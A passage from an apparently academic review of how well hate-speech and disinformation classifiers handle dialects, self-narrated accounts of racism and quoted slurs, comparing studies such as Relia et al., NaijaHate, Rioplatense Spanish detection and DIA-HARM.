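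Relia and colleagues took the single-city terms as evidence that a spatially diverse dataset can capture variation that a narrower one might miss. A dataset without Seattle or Washington might well have lacked those terms, but the overlap between cities is much more striking than the differences. If the most useful terms are nearly the same everywhere, adding more American cities will only slightly change what the classifier learns. The keyword search makes this outcome more likely because it selects for nationally known terms.

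The three local terms are also weak evidence of local dialect, because all are built from slurs known across the country. One of the Seattle phrases is the n-word followed by "is like", which could have come from almost anywhere.

The Washington phrase may have more to do with football than with Native Americans, because the city's team was then called the Redskins. In one example from the study, a known bot account in New York told "skins fans" that they were "still white trash", and the classifier counted the tweet as discrimination. In Washington, 31.6% of the accounts that posted discrimination were on lists of known bots, the highest share in any of the 100 cities, so a few automated accounts could have made a phrase look typical of the city.

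The researchers then ran the classifier on all 100 cities and found that cities where a larger proportion of the discrimination was targeted tended to have more racially motivated hate crimes, after accounting for population characteristics. They stressed that this does not show tweets cause hate crimes. It also doesn't show how accurately the classifier handles any dialect.

### What the design means for misflagging

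A classifier learns that a suspicious word can be harmless by training on harmless text that contains it. The initial training set had 14,302 harmless tweets, but only 290 of them (2%) were hard negatives, meaning that they contained a keyword. That left the classifier about 26 tweets per city from which to learn every harmless use of every slur on the list, including quotations, reclaimed slurs and jokes between friends.

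Active learning added 711 harmless tweets that the classifier had found difficult, raising the share of hard negatives to as much as 6.7%. Probably few of them contained a listed slur. Nationally, about one tweet in 220 contained a hate-speech keyword, and in the 11 cities only 8% of such tweets had one about ethnicity or nationality. At those rates, 10,000 random tweets would include about four with an ethnicity or nationality keyword. The added tweets probably helped less with reclaimed slurs than with other confusing language, such as heated arguments about race.

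The 289 discrimination tweets found in the same way may have been more valuable, because most presumably contained no listed keyword. Active learning could therefore have taught the classifier some local terms that the keyword search missed. Relia and colleagues did not report which terms these tweets contained or which cities they came from.

Some legitimate speech counts as a correct detection in this study. For example, the phrase "most racist person" was among the strongest signs of discrimination in all 21 cities, but people may well use it to complain about someone else's racism. A site that removed posts based on the classifier's output would delete such complaints along with the attacks, unless a later step reliably separated the two.

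The study does not show whether spatial diversity reduces misflagging, because Relia and colleagues did not compare their classifier with one trained on, say, 17,000 tweets from a single city. The only other training sets they reported had fewer harmless tweets and gave lower F1 and AUC scores. They also reported no error rates by dialect or city, so the classifier could perform much worse for some speakers than its overall F1 of 0.86 suggests.

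In *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Lwowski, Rad and Rios (2022) later labelled 14,090 tweets from 15 American cities and used them to test five types of classifier trained on OLID, an existing dataset of offensive tweets. The average false-positive rate ranged from 9.3% in Miami to 16.7% in Phoenix. When they grouped the tweets by dialect, using the model by Blodgett and colleagues, the rate was 15.4% for AAE and 9.2% for standard American English.

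These rates are higher than one would expect for everyday posts, because the researchers found many of the tweets by searching for offensive words and phrases. All the tweets came from a collection about Covid-19 in early 2020, so part of the variation between cities reflects what people were discussing. The miss rates differed too, so it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain if the classifiers caught the same share of offensive tweets everywhere.

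The classifiers misflagged AAE more often, but their false-positive rate in a city was almost unrelated to its share of Black residents. Lwowski and colleagues suggest that this is because many African Americans use AAE only some of the time, and because local topics affected the errors more. Choosing cities by their demographics or hate crimes may therefore still yield too little of the dialect that classifiers misflag.

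## Can a classifier tell an attack from an account of being attacked?

People who write about being abused usually have to repeat some of the abuse. "They called me a [slur] at work" contains the same slur as the insult it reports, and a classifier that has learned to treat the slur as a sign of hate may give both a high score. A site that removes the sentence silences a victim describing their own experience.

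Lee (2023), in *Won't you be my neighbor?*, had access to millions of posts from a social network for American neighbourhoods. Algorithms and users both censored posts about racial discrimination more than posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. The pattern held for five widely used moderation algorithms, including then-recent large language models. Both groups of posts were complaints, so a negative tone can't easily explain the difference. Vocabulary might explain it, because people who write about racism name racial groups and sometimes quote slurs.

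A higher flagging rate doesn't prove that every flag was a mistake, because someone complaining about a racist neighbour can also break a rule, for instance by threatening the neighbour. But the users' behaviour is still a concern for any platform that trains a classifier on user reports.

Lee also found that people who only saw this censorship felt more alienated from the community and the platform. Rewording the guidelines that users see made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence such posts. This changes what people report but does not directly affect an algorithm's scores.

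### Counting pronouns

Relia and colleagues had to separate attacks from self-narration in a second step because their training data labeled both "discrimination". The annotators may not have applied that label consistently. Their definition required a tweet to be against someone or something, which, taken literally, excludes self-narration. But the instructions also mentioned tweets that discuss discrimination, which would include it.

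The second step is a simple rule, applied only to tweets that the classifier has already labelled discrimination. Such a tweet counts as self-narration if it contains at least one of the words "I", "me", "mine", "my", "we", "us", "our" and "ours", and if its first-person pronouns outnumber its second- and third-person pronouns combined. All other discrimination tweets count as targeted. If *F*, *S* and *T* are the numbers of first-, second- and third-person pronouns, a tweet is self-narration when

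*F* > *S* + *T*

A tweet that meets this condition must have at least one first-person pronoun, so the majority test is enough by itself.

The researchers had first looked for any first-person pronoun, as earlier work on Reddit had done. This let through tweets such as one that begins "I think so-called white trash turns to white supremacy" and goes on to call them "uppity whites". The tweet has one "I" and two instances of "they're", so it counts as an attack under the majority condition. In a check of 1,000 randomly chosen tweets, adding the condition reduced false positives by 75%.

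A false positive in that check is an attack that the rule mistakes for self-narration. For a site that deletes attacks and keeps self-narration, a misflag is self-narration mistaken for an attack. The majority condition can't reduce misflags, because adding a condition can only shrink the set of tweets that count as self-narration. Any genuine accounts it removes from that set are classified as attacks, and Relia and colleagues did not report how many there were. They also reported the 75% fall in false positives without the counts, so the number could have fallen from 200 to 50 or from 20 to 5.

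The two steps together determine how many accounts of being attacked a site would delete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier labels 80% of these accounts as discrimination and the rule then sorts 40% of those as attacks. The site would delete 32% of all the accounts. The rest would stay up, either because the rule sorted them correctly or because the classifier missed them.

### Testing the rule on constructed sentences

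The rule is simple enough to check by hand. In these constructed examples, assume that the classifier has labelled every sentence discrimination.

| Sentence | First person | Second and third person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| They called me a [slur] at work | 1 | 1 | Attack (wrong) |
| They called me a [slur] at work in front of my kids | 2 | 1 | Self-narration (right) |
| He called my mother a [slur] and told her to go home | 1 | 2 | Attack (wrong) |
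| Got called a [slur] on the bus again | 0 | 0 | Attack (wrong) |
| I don't want any [slur]s on my street | 2 | 0 | Self-narration (wrong) |
| You are a [slur] | 0 | 1 | Attack (right) |

The first two sentences describe the same event, and the rule classifies them differently only because the second includes "my kids". A tie always counts as an attack, and ties are likely in short accounts, which often name one attacker and one victim.

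A rule that assumes the writer is the main character works less well for witnesses' accounts than for victims'. Someone writing about a mother's experience needs pronouns for the attacker and the mother, but may need none for the writer. Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025) point out that encounters with racism differ according to a person's role and the setting. The rule fits only some of those roles, even though Relia and colleagues' own definition of self-narration includes witnessing.

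The fifth sentence is a plain attack that passes as self-narration because the speaker describes personal preferences. Anyone who knew the rule could get an attack past it by adding "in my opinion" a few times.

The result also depends on how the program handles contractions. It finds two third-person pronouns in the "white trash" tweet only if it splits "they're" into "they" and "are". Otherwise it finds only one first-person pronoun and counts the attack as self-narration. Relia and colleagues do not say how they handled contractions or which second- and third-person pronouns they counted.

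### What dialects do to the count

A program that counts pronouns can find different numbers of them in reports of the same insult, depending on the speaker's dialect. The next table pairs standard English sentences with dialect versions, assuming that the program recognizes only standard spellings.

| Sentence | First person | Second and third person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those boys called me a [slur] | 1 | 0 | Self-narration |
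| Them boys called me a [slur] | 1 | 1 | Attack |
| I don't shop there any more, they called me a [slur] | 2 | 1 | Self-narration |
| Iont shop there no more, they called me a [slur] | 1 | 1 | Attack |
| I got called a [slur] at work again | 1 | 0 | Self-narration |
| Kena called a [slur] at work again | 0 | 0 | Attack |

In African American English (AAE) and several other dialects, "them" can mean "those", as in "them boys", but a program that matches words will count it as a pronoun. "Iont" is an AAE spelling of "I don't", and a program that doesn't recognise it misses the "I". In Singapore English, "kena" marks something unpleasant that happened to someone, and speakers often leave out the subject when it is obvious.

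A Jamaican writer who uses "mi" for "I", "me" and "my" could write it five times without the program detecting a first-person pronoun. Mentioning the writer's children wouldn't help, because "my kids" would also start with "mi".

The pronoun count can also miss attacks. "I'm sick of you [slur]s" has one first-person and one second-person pronoun, and a tie counts as an attack. If the writer uses "yinz", the Pittsburgh word for plural "you", the same sentence counts as self-narration unless "yinz" is on the list of second-person pronouns.

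A local speaker could add most of these forms to the list in an afternoon. Dropped subjects are harder, because there is no word to add. They would make the rule much harder to use in Spanish, where the verb ending usually shows who is acting and speakers leave out the pronoun. A Spanish list would need "vos", the usual word for "you" in Rioplatense Spanish, as well as "tú".

These examples show how the rule can fail, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would need accounts of being attacked written by speakers of each dialect. Relia and colleagues checked 1,000 tweets, which would be only ten per city if spread evenly over the study's 100 cities, and they reported no results by place.

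This uncertainty affects the study's main finding, the link between a city's proportion of attacks and its hate crimes. The rule classed 91% of the discrimination in Woodbury, New Jersey, as attacks, compared with 2% in Providence, Rhode Island, and attacks outnumbered self-narration in 36 of the 100 cities. Some of the variation between cities may come from how people use pronouns, since a city whose residents often leave out "I" would appear more hostile than it is.

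### Learning the difference from examples

Researchers can label attacks and accounts separately and train a classifier on both, instead of writing a rule. In *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did this for racial microaggressions, which are subtle and often unintended slights such as "You're too pretty for a Black girl". They collected 2,000 "acts", posts that commit a microaggression against Black people, and 1,264 "recalls", posts in which someone describes experiencing one. The posts came from Reddit and a Tumblr site where people share such experiences.

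Fifteen people helped check the labels in workshops and at home. Six were Black, and their judgements settled disagreements among the others. Black and non-Black participants sometimes read a post quite differently. Non-Black participants took "Do Black people even tan?" for an innocent question, while Black participants saw a belittling stereotype presented as curiosity. Overall agreement on acts was good, with a kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

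The paper reports that each participant labelled about 300 posts and that every post got at least three labels. Fifteen participants would have produced about 4,500 labels, less than half of the 9,792 needed for 3,264 posts, so the researchers probably labelled posts too.

The researchers trained several classifiers on 1,680 posts and tested them on another 420, with equal numbers of acts and recalls. The best was RoBERTa, a language model that takes the surrounding words into account, with a reported accuracy of 95.4%. Two similar models, XLNet and BERT, reached 91.7% and 90.6%. Older methods, which mostly rely on counts of words and phrases, scored between 54.5% and 73.3%, where guessing would give 50%. (RoBERTa's reported precision and recall imply an accuracy closer to 93% on a balanced test, but this hardly changes the comparison.)

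The way the researchers collected the posts probably made it easier to reach an accuracy as high as 95%. To find acts, they searched for phrases such as "black people" and "black guy", mostly in forums for jokes, opinions and arguments. To find recalls, they searched for phrases such as "As a black woman" and "I'm a black man", mostly in forums such as Blackladies and interracialdating. Only four forums were on both lists. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising a search phrase or a forum's typical style, without learning to recognise a report of an insult.

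The older methods could also have used the search phrases, yet they did poorly, which is some evidence against this explanation. RoBERTa must have picked up something more complicated, but that could still be the difference between a joke forum and a support forum.

Gunturi and colleagues examined this using integrated gradients, which estimate how much each word contributed to a model's decision. "Why" pointed towards an act, since many acts are questions about why Black people supposedly do something. "Friend", "job", "manager" and "office" pointed towards a recall, because people telling a story say where it happened and who was there. These words are sensible clues that someone is telling a story, but a racist anecdote about a colleague would contain them too.

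First-person pronouns were common in both kinds of post. People recalling an experience used them to say who they were and what had happened to them, while people committing a microaggression used them to defend themselves in advance. One post of the second kind begins "I am not a racist" and complains that the writer "can't hear the movie over all the noise they make" when sitting near Black people. It uses "I" three times and "it" and "they" once each, so Relia and colleagues' rule would treat it as self-narration. The rule would treat one post recalling an experience as an attack, because it includes the words "They always said it was a joke but they kept doing it" and has no first-person pronouns.

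The researchers also found that recalls often use past tense verbs, but some dialects mark the past tense differently. In Nigerian Pidgin, "dem call me" can mean "they called me", with no ending on the verb. A classifier that learned to look for past tense endings might therefore miss that the writer is reporting something. Gunturi and colleagues recruited only workshop participants between 19 and 26 and studied only posts about racism in the United States, so their results can't show whether the classifier would work on accounts from elsewhere.

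Also, every post in their test was either an attack or an account of one. Most posts on a site are neither, and some are both, such as an angry account of racism that insults another group in return.

### Using a slur and mentioning one

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", and someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. People also mention words when they repeat what someone else said. In "They called me a [slur] at work", the attackers used the slur and the writer only mentions it.

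Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether classifiers can make this distinction in counterspeech, which is speech that answers hateful or false statements. One hateful statement in their data is "Jews are born greedy", and the reply begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". Across 1,826 pairs of statements and replies, covering hate and misinformation, the longest run of words shared by statement and reply averaged 3.4 words.

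The researchers first asked language models whether each text used or mentioned hateful language. GPT-4, the best overall, mistook 20.0% of the mentions for uses and 4.4% of the uses for mentions. They then asked a more practical question, whether each text was hate speech, and ran the same texts through several existing classifiers.

| System | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
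|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4.4% | 61.1% |

GPT-4 made fewer errors of both kinds than most of the others. Perspective's insult score flagged the least counterspeech, but only because it flagged little overall. The test was small, and most of these figures have a margin of error of five to ten percentage points.

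GPT-4's errors on the two tasks were related. Counting hate speech and misinformation together, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the counterspeech in which it had confused use with mention, and 4.5% of the rest. This fits the explanation that the confusion caused the wrong flags, but doesn't prove it, since some texts may be harder for both tasks.

GPT-4's error rate also varied with the group being defended. It wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people, 9.1% of those defending people of colour and 0.8% of those defending migrants. It also wrongly flagged 28.6% of replies with quotation marks, which usually show that the words are someone else's, compared with 7.2% of those without. Judging by the percentages, only about seven replies had quotation marks, so this result is weak evidence. The researchers suggest that writers who quote word for word tend to repeat more severe language.

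Accounts of being attacked may be harder to classify correctly than counterspeech. A reply to a hateful claim usually says that the claim is wrong, and in the misinformation tests the researchers found fewer errors when writers condemned a statement strongly, with words such as "fake" and "lies". Someone who writes "They called me a [slur] at work" doesn't condemn the insult because they expect readers to know it was wrong. The counterspeech about hate also came from experts writing careful replies, not from people telling friends about a bad day in their own dialect.

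Prompting partly corrected the errors. The researchers gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and showed it examples to reason through step by step. The share of counterspeech it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell from 80.0% to 77.6%. With 1,000 texts of each kind, that would mean 73 fewer wrong flags and 24 more missed hateful statements. Either the examples or the instruction alone removed about two-fifths of the wrong flags.

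A platform that adopted such instructions would have to watch for people who exploit them. Gligorić and colleagues warn that writers can use mentioned language to disguise what they mean. For example, "My grandad always said [slur]s can't be trusted" is formally a mention, but most readers would take it as an endorsement. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that some people object to certain slurs even in quotation.

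### Newer models and harmless uses of slurs

GPT-4's successors still make this error. In their 2026 Twitter study, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues found that quoted hate speech caused some of the wrong flags, but they did not report how often this affected people describing their own experiences.

Chance and Chang doubted that better definitions in a model's instructions would be enough to classify reclaimed slurs correctly. Instructions worked well for counterspeech, but the two tasks need different information. When someone quotes a slur to reject it, the evidence is usually in the text. Whether a slur is friendly can depend on who is speaking and to whom, and instructions can't supply that if the classifier sees only the words.

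Self-narration falls between the two. The grammar of "He called me a [slur]" attributes the slur to someone else, so a capable model should be able to recognise that. "Got [slur]ed on the bus again, love this city" requires the reader to work out that the writer is the victim and that "love this city" is sarcastic.

### A matter of place or of function?

An attack and an account of being attacked differ in what the writer is using the words to do, and people in every city write both. Collecting text from more places will therefore not teach a classifier the difference unless someone labels it. Relia and colleagues gathered discrimination tweets from 11 cities, but while attacks and accounts shared a label, adding a hundred more cities would only have added more examples of both under that label. Their system separated the two with a pronoun rule, which the researchers wrote by hand and did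 not derive from the geographically diverse data.

Place also matters because people signal in different ways that they are quoting someone. An AAE speaker may introduce a quotation with "talmbout", from "talking about", where another American would write "he was like". A reader who doesn't know this could mistake the quoted insult for the writer's own, and so could a classifier trained only on accounts in standard English. Local examples would help if their labels distinguished attacks from accounts of being attacked.

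Labelling attacks separately from self-narration need not take much work. Annotators could go back through the 1,698 discrimination tweets (about 154 per city) from the original keyword search by Relia and colleagues, which is almost exactly the number of posts on which Gunturi and colleagues trained their classifiers. Researchers could then train a classifier on ten of the cities, test it on the eleventh, and repeat this for each city in turn. If the classifier recognised accounts from an unfamiliar city as well as those from familiar ones, most of the improvement would come from the labels rather than from geographic diversity. If it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar city, it would also need examples from each place.

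## Does local or geographically diverse data reduce misflagging?

A company that wants a hate-speech classifier for Nigeria could improve its training data in several ways. It could use local data (posts by Nigerians) or pool posts from many countries, with or without Nigeria. It could also collect Nigerian posts by more varied methods than a keyword search, so that the same number of examples covers a wider range of language. Only the pooled data is geographically diverse, so success with purely Nigerian data isn't evidence that geographic diversity helps.

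Local data has the strongest evidence for reducing misflagging. In Nigeria, training on local data made classifiers much better at ranking hateful tweets above harmless ones, which almost certainly means fewer wrong flags. The evidence on data pooled from different regions is mixed and comes mostly from artificial text.

### Nigerian tweets and Nigerian annotators

*NaijaHate* draws on 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million people whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% of the tweets are in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, with smaller amounts of Hausa and Yoruba. Four Nigerian annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled 35,976 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Three of them judged each tweet, and all three agreed 90% of the time.

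Most of the labelled tweets were used for testing, which left 4,012 for training. The first test set was a random sample of 29,999 tweets, of which only 49 (0.16%) were hateful. The second had 1,965 tweets that at least one of ten classifiers had scored highly, and half of them were hateful.

Developers usually build a modern classifier in two stages. They first pretrain a language model on large amounts of unlabelled text, then train it further on labelled examples. The team varied both stages and measured average precision, which summarises how well a classifier ranks hateful tweets above the rest.

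| Labelled examples | Language model | Random tweets | High-scoring tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (US posts) | XLM-T | 0.6% | 51.8% |
| HSCodeMix (Nigerian) | XLM-T | 1.9% | 63.7% |
| HERDPhobia (Nigerian) | XLM-T | 3.3% | 68.9% |
| NaijaHate | XLM-T | 22.5% | 84.5% |
| NaijaHate | NaijaXLM-T, smaller version | 33.1% | 90.2% |
| NaijaHate | NaijaXLM-T, full version | 33.7% | 89.3% |
| NaijaHate | BERTweet | 34.0% | 88.5% |
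| Perspective's own | Perspective | 4.3% | 60.2% |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 3.1% | 60.3% |

The first four rows all use XLM-T, a language model pretrained partly on tweets in many languages, so they differ only in the labelled examples. With American examples, the classifier did little better than random ranking, which would give about 0.16% on the random tweets and about 50% on the high-scoring ones.

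Using training data from the right country was not enough. HERDPhobia is Nigerian, but it covers only hate against Fulani herdsmen, so a classifier trained on it did poorly on other hate, such as misogyny. HSCodeMix covers general hate speech, but its tweets come from the EndSARS protests and the 2023 presidential election. On random tweets, classifiers trained on either dataset did no better than Perspective, which had no special training for Nigeria.

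The rise from 0.6% to 22.5% is too large to be sampling error, but geography may not explain all of it. The datasets also differ in how their builders found and labelled the posts. The same annotators labelled NaijaHate's training and test tweets under the same guidelines, which gave classifiers trained on NaijaHate an advantage unrelated to dialect. A fairer comparison would use an American dataset built by the same methods.

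Local pretraining also helped. The smaller version of NaijaXLM-T has the same design as XLM-T and had extra pretraining on the same number of tweets (198 million), but its tweets were all Nigerian. This raised average precision from 22.5% to 33.1%. Using all 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets added almost nothing more. BERTweet, which was pretrained on English tweets in general, did just as well, perhaps because most Nigerian tweets are in English and some were probably in its pretraining data.

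The informal style of training text may matter as much as where it comes from. A version of the general-purpose model XLM-R with extra pretraining on news in Nigerian Pidgin scored 19.1%, no better than the 22.1% for XLM-R without it. Local labels also can't make up for an unsuitable language model. mDeBERTaV3, trained on the same 4,012 tweets, still ranked hateful tweets no better than chance.

### From average precision to wrong flags

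The team did not report false-positive rates, but its results allow some inferences about them because all the classifiers ranked the same random tweets. If two classifiers catch the same share of the hateful tweets, the one with higher precision must flag fewer legitimate tweets.

An average precision of 0.6% means that precision was 1.2% or less at the points in the classifier's ranking where at least half of the hateful tweets appeared. A moderator reading down the list to any of those tweets would have read more than 80 legitimate tweets for every hateful one. With local training, a moderator could find 60% of the hateful tweets by reading the top-scoring 1% of tweets, which would contain about nine legitimate tweets for every hateful one.

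A site that flagged that top 1% would misflag about 0.9% of legitimate tweets. To catch 76% of hateful tweets, it would have to flag the top 10% and misflag about 9.9% of legitimate tweets. That modest increase in recall would multiply the misflags by eleven. Comparing two classifiers' false-positive rates is therefore of little use unless their recall is the same.

The study has one direct example of a misflag that local data prevented. "Ya k\*ke" means "how are you" in Hausa, but the second word is spelled like an antisemitic slur in English. The classifier trained on American posts gave tweets with this greeting very high hate scores, but the one trained on NaijaHate didn't. The team did not count how often such errors happened. Only about 1% of the tweets are in Hausa, so this greeting can't account for much of the improvement.

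The study also doesn't report separate results for Nigerian English, Pidgin and Hausa, or compare legitimate Nigerian posts with those from other countries. The classifier may have improved for Nigerians without closing the gap between them and, say, Americans.

Researchers could learn more from the same data, which the team has released along with its models. The random sample contains 29,950 tweets that aren't hateful, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Recall is harder to measure because the sample contains only 49 hateful tweets. If a classifier catches 29 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 72%.

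### More variety from the same place

The team collected the 4,012 training tweets in two ways. It first searched for 89 words associated with hate and 45 names for groups that are often targets, and annotators labelled 1,607 of the resulting tweets. It then used a form of active learning. It trained a classifier on the keyword tweets, ran it on 100 million others, had 100 of the top-scoring tenth labelled, added them to the training data and repeated the process. This produced 2,405 usable examples after 25 rounds.

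Active learning found much more varied hate than the keyword search. Of the hateful tweets it found, 72.5% contained none of the keywords, compared with 7.5% in the keyword set and 93.8% in the random sample. Active learning therefore came much closer to the hate that people actually post.

To test whether variety helped, the team cut both sets to the same size, with the same proportions of hateful, offensive and neutral tweets. The classifiers trained on the active-learning tweets consistently had higher average precision on the random sample. The gain was largest for models not pretrained on African text, such as BERTweet. Among classifiers trained on the keyword tweets, NaijaXLM-T clearly beat BERTweet, so varied local pretraining seems to partly make up for a lack of variety in the labelled examples.

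This is a well-controlled test of diversity, but the diversity isn't geographic, since every tweet in both sets came from Nigerian users. The gain may also come from hard negatives (harmless tweets that the classifier easily mistakes for hate) rather than variety. About three-quarters of the tweets found by active learning were not hateful, even though an earlier version of the classifier had ranked them in its top tenth, so many were hard negatives. The team measured variety only among the hateful tweets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied hate from the effect of more hard negatives. The harmless tweets may matter more for reducing misflagging.

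### Spanish in Argentina and elsewhere

Words also change meaning between Spanish-speaking countries. In Spain, "trola" means a lie, while in Rioplatense Spanish it is an insult for a woman, roughly "whore". A classifier trained on data from Spain could miss the insult, and one trained on data from Argentina could misflag a Spaniard complaining about a lie. Castillo-López and colleagues studied transfer between Spanish varieties in 2023, and *NaijaHate* cites their work as evidence that patterns of hate learned from one dialect transfer poorly to another. Poor transfer is a reason to expect local data to help, but it can result in missed hate as well as misflags.

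*Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (Pérez, Miguel and Cotik, 2024) compared a locally trained classifier with general-purpose language models. The local classifier was BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, with extra pretraining on about five million local tweets and then training on 36,420 labelled replies to Argentine news outlets. The general-purpose models received a definition of hate speech, a statement that the tweets were in Rioplatense Spanish, and 12 worked examples. The test set had 5,670 replies, of which 479 were hateful towards women, LGBTI people, poor people or ethnic and national groups.

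| System | Precision | Recall | Wrong labels per 100 right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| BETO, locally trained | 72.9% | 56.3% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2% | 61.2% | 155 |
| Mixtral | 25.1% | 83.8% | 298 |
| Aya | 11.9% | 93.0% | 740 |

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and BETO is the most useful for judging misflagging, because their recall was similar. GPT-3.5 caught slightly more hate than BETO but gave more than four times as many wrong labels. Mixtral and Aya flagged much more often, and a higher threshold might have improved their results.

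One wrongly flagged comment was a reply to a news story about Mapuche people, an indigenous group, resisting eviction from land in Villa Mascardi. The reader wrote, with obvious sarcasm, that it was strange "the millionaire squatters" were not going to be evicted. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral both labelled the comment racist towards the Mapuche, although its target was rich landowners. Avoiding this error required some knowledge of Argentine politics or recognising the joke, and had little to do with dialect.

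BETO's advantage can't all be due to local knowledge. It was trained on thousands of replies from the same source as the test set, labelled under the same scheme, while the other models were given only 12. The study didn't include a classifier trained on 36,420 posts from Spain or Mexico, which would have been a better comparison. Local pretraining had a smaller and clearer effect, raising BETO's average F1 from 0.570 to 0.614. The general-purpose models are also several generations old, so newer ones may have closed much of the gap. Even GPT-3.5 beat BETO on hate against LGBTI people, which often relied on irony instead of slurs.

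Pérez and colleagues also compared replies with and without regional words, using a list from a crowdsourced dictionary. All three systems they tested did better when regional words were present, with BETO's F1 rising from 0.48 to 0.60. This doesn't show that they handled the dialect well, because many of the regional words were themselves insults, and 16% of the comments with regional words were hateful, compared with 9% of all comments. A classifier could do well on such a test by treating regional words as signs of abuse, which would lead it to misflag harmless uses of them.

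### Balancing two dialects

Pooling data helps only if the labels are right. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2025) reports a 2020 experiment that shows why. The experiment removed white-aligned tweets from the 2018 Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues until the training set had equal numbers of tweets in white-aligned English and African American English (AAE).

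In one version, the AAE tweets were more often labelled abusive than the white-aligned ones, as in the original data. In the other, both dialects had the same mix of labels. For each label, the table gives the share of tweets that the classifier wrongly gave that label, out of those that annotators had labelled as something else.

| Label wrongly given | Original label mix: AAE | Original label mix: white-aligned | Equal label mix: AAE | Equal label mix: white-aligned |
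|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 8.9% | 4.5% | 10.7% | 4.9% |
| Hateful | 2.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Normal | 2.9% | 8.1% | 3.4% | 6.5% |

When the training data had equal numbers of tweets from each dialect group, the classifier still wrongly labelled tweets by African American English (AAE) speakers "abusive" at about twice the rate for other speakers. Equalising the mix of labels across the groups reversed the smaller gap for "hateful" but did not help with "abusive". Both training sets kept the labels of annotators who probably misread some of the AAE, so the classifier was probably trained on more of the same mistakes. The test tweets had the same kind of labels, so the true error rates are uncertain.

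Balancing may still have helped. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset without balancing it, and it wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive. But they used an older type of neural network, and Iftimie and Zinn did not train their own model on unbalanced data, so the fall to 8.9% may be due to the better model.

### Pooling fifty rewritten dialects

In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on pooled data and did report false-positive rates. They studied disinformation, not hate speech, so a false positive is a true story flagged as fake. They used Multi-VALUE's rewriting rules to turn nine existing datasets into about 195,000 texts in 50 English dialects, then trained ten detectors on standard English, dialect text only, or both.

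On average across detectors and dialects, detectors trained on standard English had a false-positive rate on human-written dialect text 0.6 percentage points higher than their rate on standard English. Training only on dialect text put the rate 4.7 points above that same baseline, and training on both put it 11.3 points above. Some of the underlying figures are estimates, and much of the last increase comes from one older detector, dEFEND, without which the 11.3 points would be about 7.7.

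This seems to show that diverse training data made misflagging worse, but the miss rates complicate that conclusion. The results below are for text rewritten as Nigerian English, with the false-positive rate first and the miss rate second.

| Detector | Trained on standard English | Trained on dialects | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 1.8% / 4.9% | 6.6% / 2.3% | 6.4% / 2.3% |
| BERT | 3.7% / 4.6% | 5.8% / 3.2% | 13.3% / 1.4% |
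| RoBERTa | 1.8% / 4.5% | 8.3% / 1.4% | 2.6% / 5.0% |
| mBERT | 2.7% / 5.0% | 3.1% / 5.5% | 10.0% / 2.9% |
| dEFEND | 1.2% / 8.4% | 6.8% / 15.3% | 44.9% / 4.2% |

In most cases where false positives rose, misses fell. After dialect training, mDeBERTa flagged more true stories but missed fewer false ones, which is also what lowering its threshold would do. Its ability to tell the two apart may not have changed. dEFEND is the clearest exception, since dialect-only training made both of its error rates much worse. Both rates also rose slightly for mBERT with dialect-only training and for RoBERTa with both kinds of text. To find out whether diverse data did harm, the researchers would have to adjust the thresholds until the miss rates matched and then compare the false positives.

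In an analysis of errors caused by dialect, 81.4% of the false positives had confidence scores above 0.95, so even raising the threshold to 0.95 would remove fewer than a fifth of them. Twitter posts made up a third of the test data but 71.7% of these false positives, which is a concern for anyone planning to use such a detector on social media.

Lucas and colleagues also trained detectors on one dialect at a time and tested them on each of the other 49, for a total of 2,450 pairs. The results depended far more on the model than on the dialects. mDeBERTa scored almost equally well on every pair, with an average F1 of 97.2%, while XLM-R, another multilingual model, averaged only 39.8%.

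The mDeBERTa result suggests that differences in grammar are a small obstacle for a good model. It doesn't show that a hate-speech classifier trained in one country will work in another, because all 50 versions of a text have the same content and largely the same vocabulary. The rewriting rules don't produce greetings like "ya k\*ke" or give words like "trola" a second meaning.

Some of the rewritten text is also implausible. For example, the program changed "Our democracy is" to "Our democracys are". Lucas and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the problem, since real dialect writing varies in more ways than their rules cover. But the results could also overstate the problem, because a detector may perform worse on sentences that no speaker would write.

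With no examples in its instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, had an F1 of 18.1% on dialect text. Two examples in standard English raised this to 62.3%, but the same two examples rewritten in the matching dialect raised it only to 23.8%. Clumsy text might also explain this smaller gain, and examples written by real speakers might have worked better.

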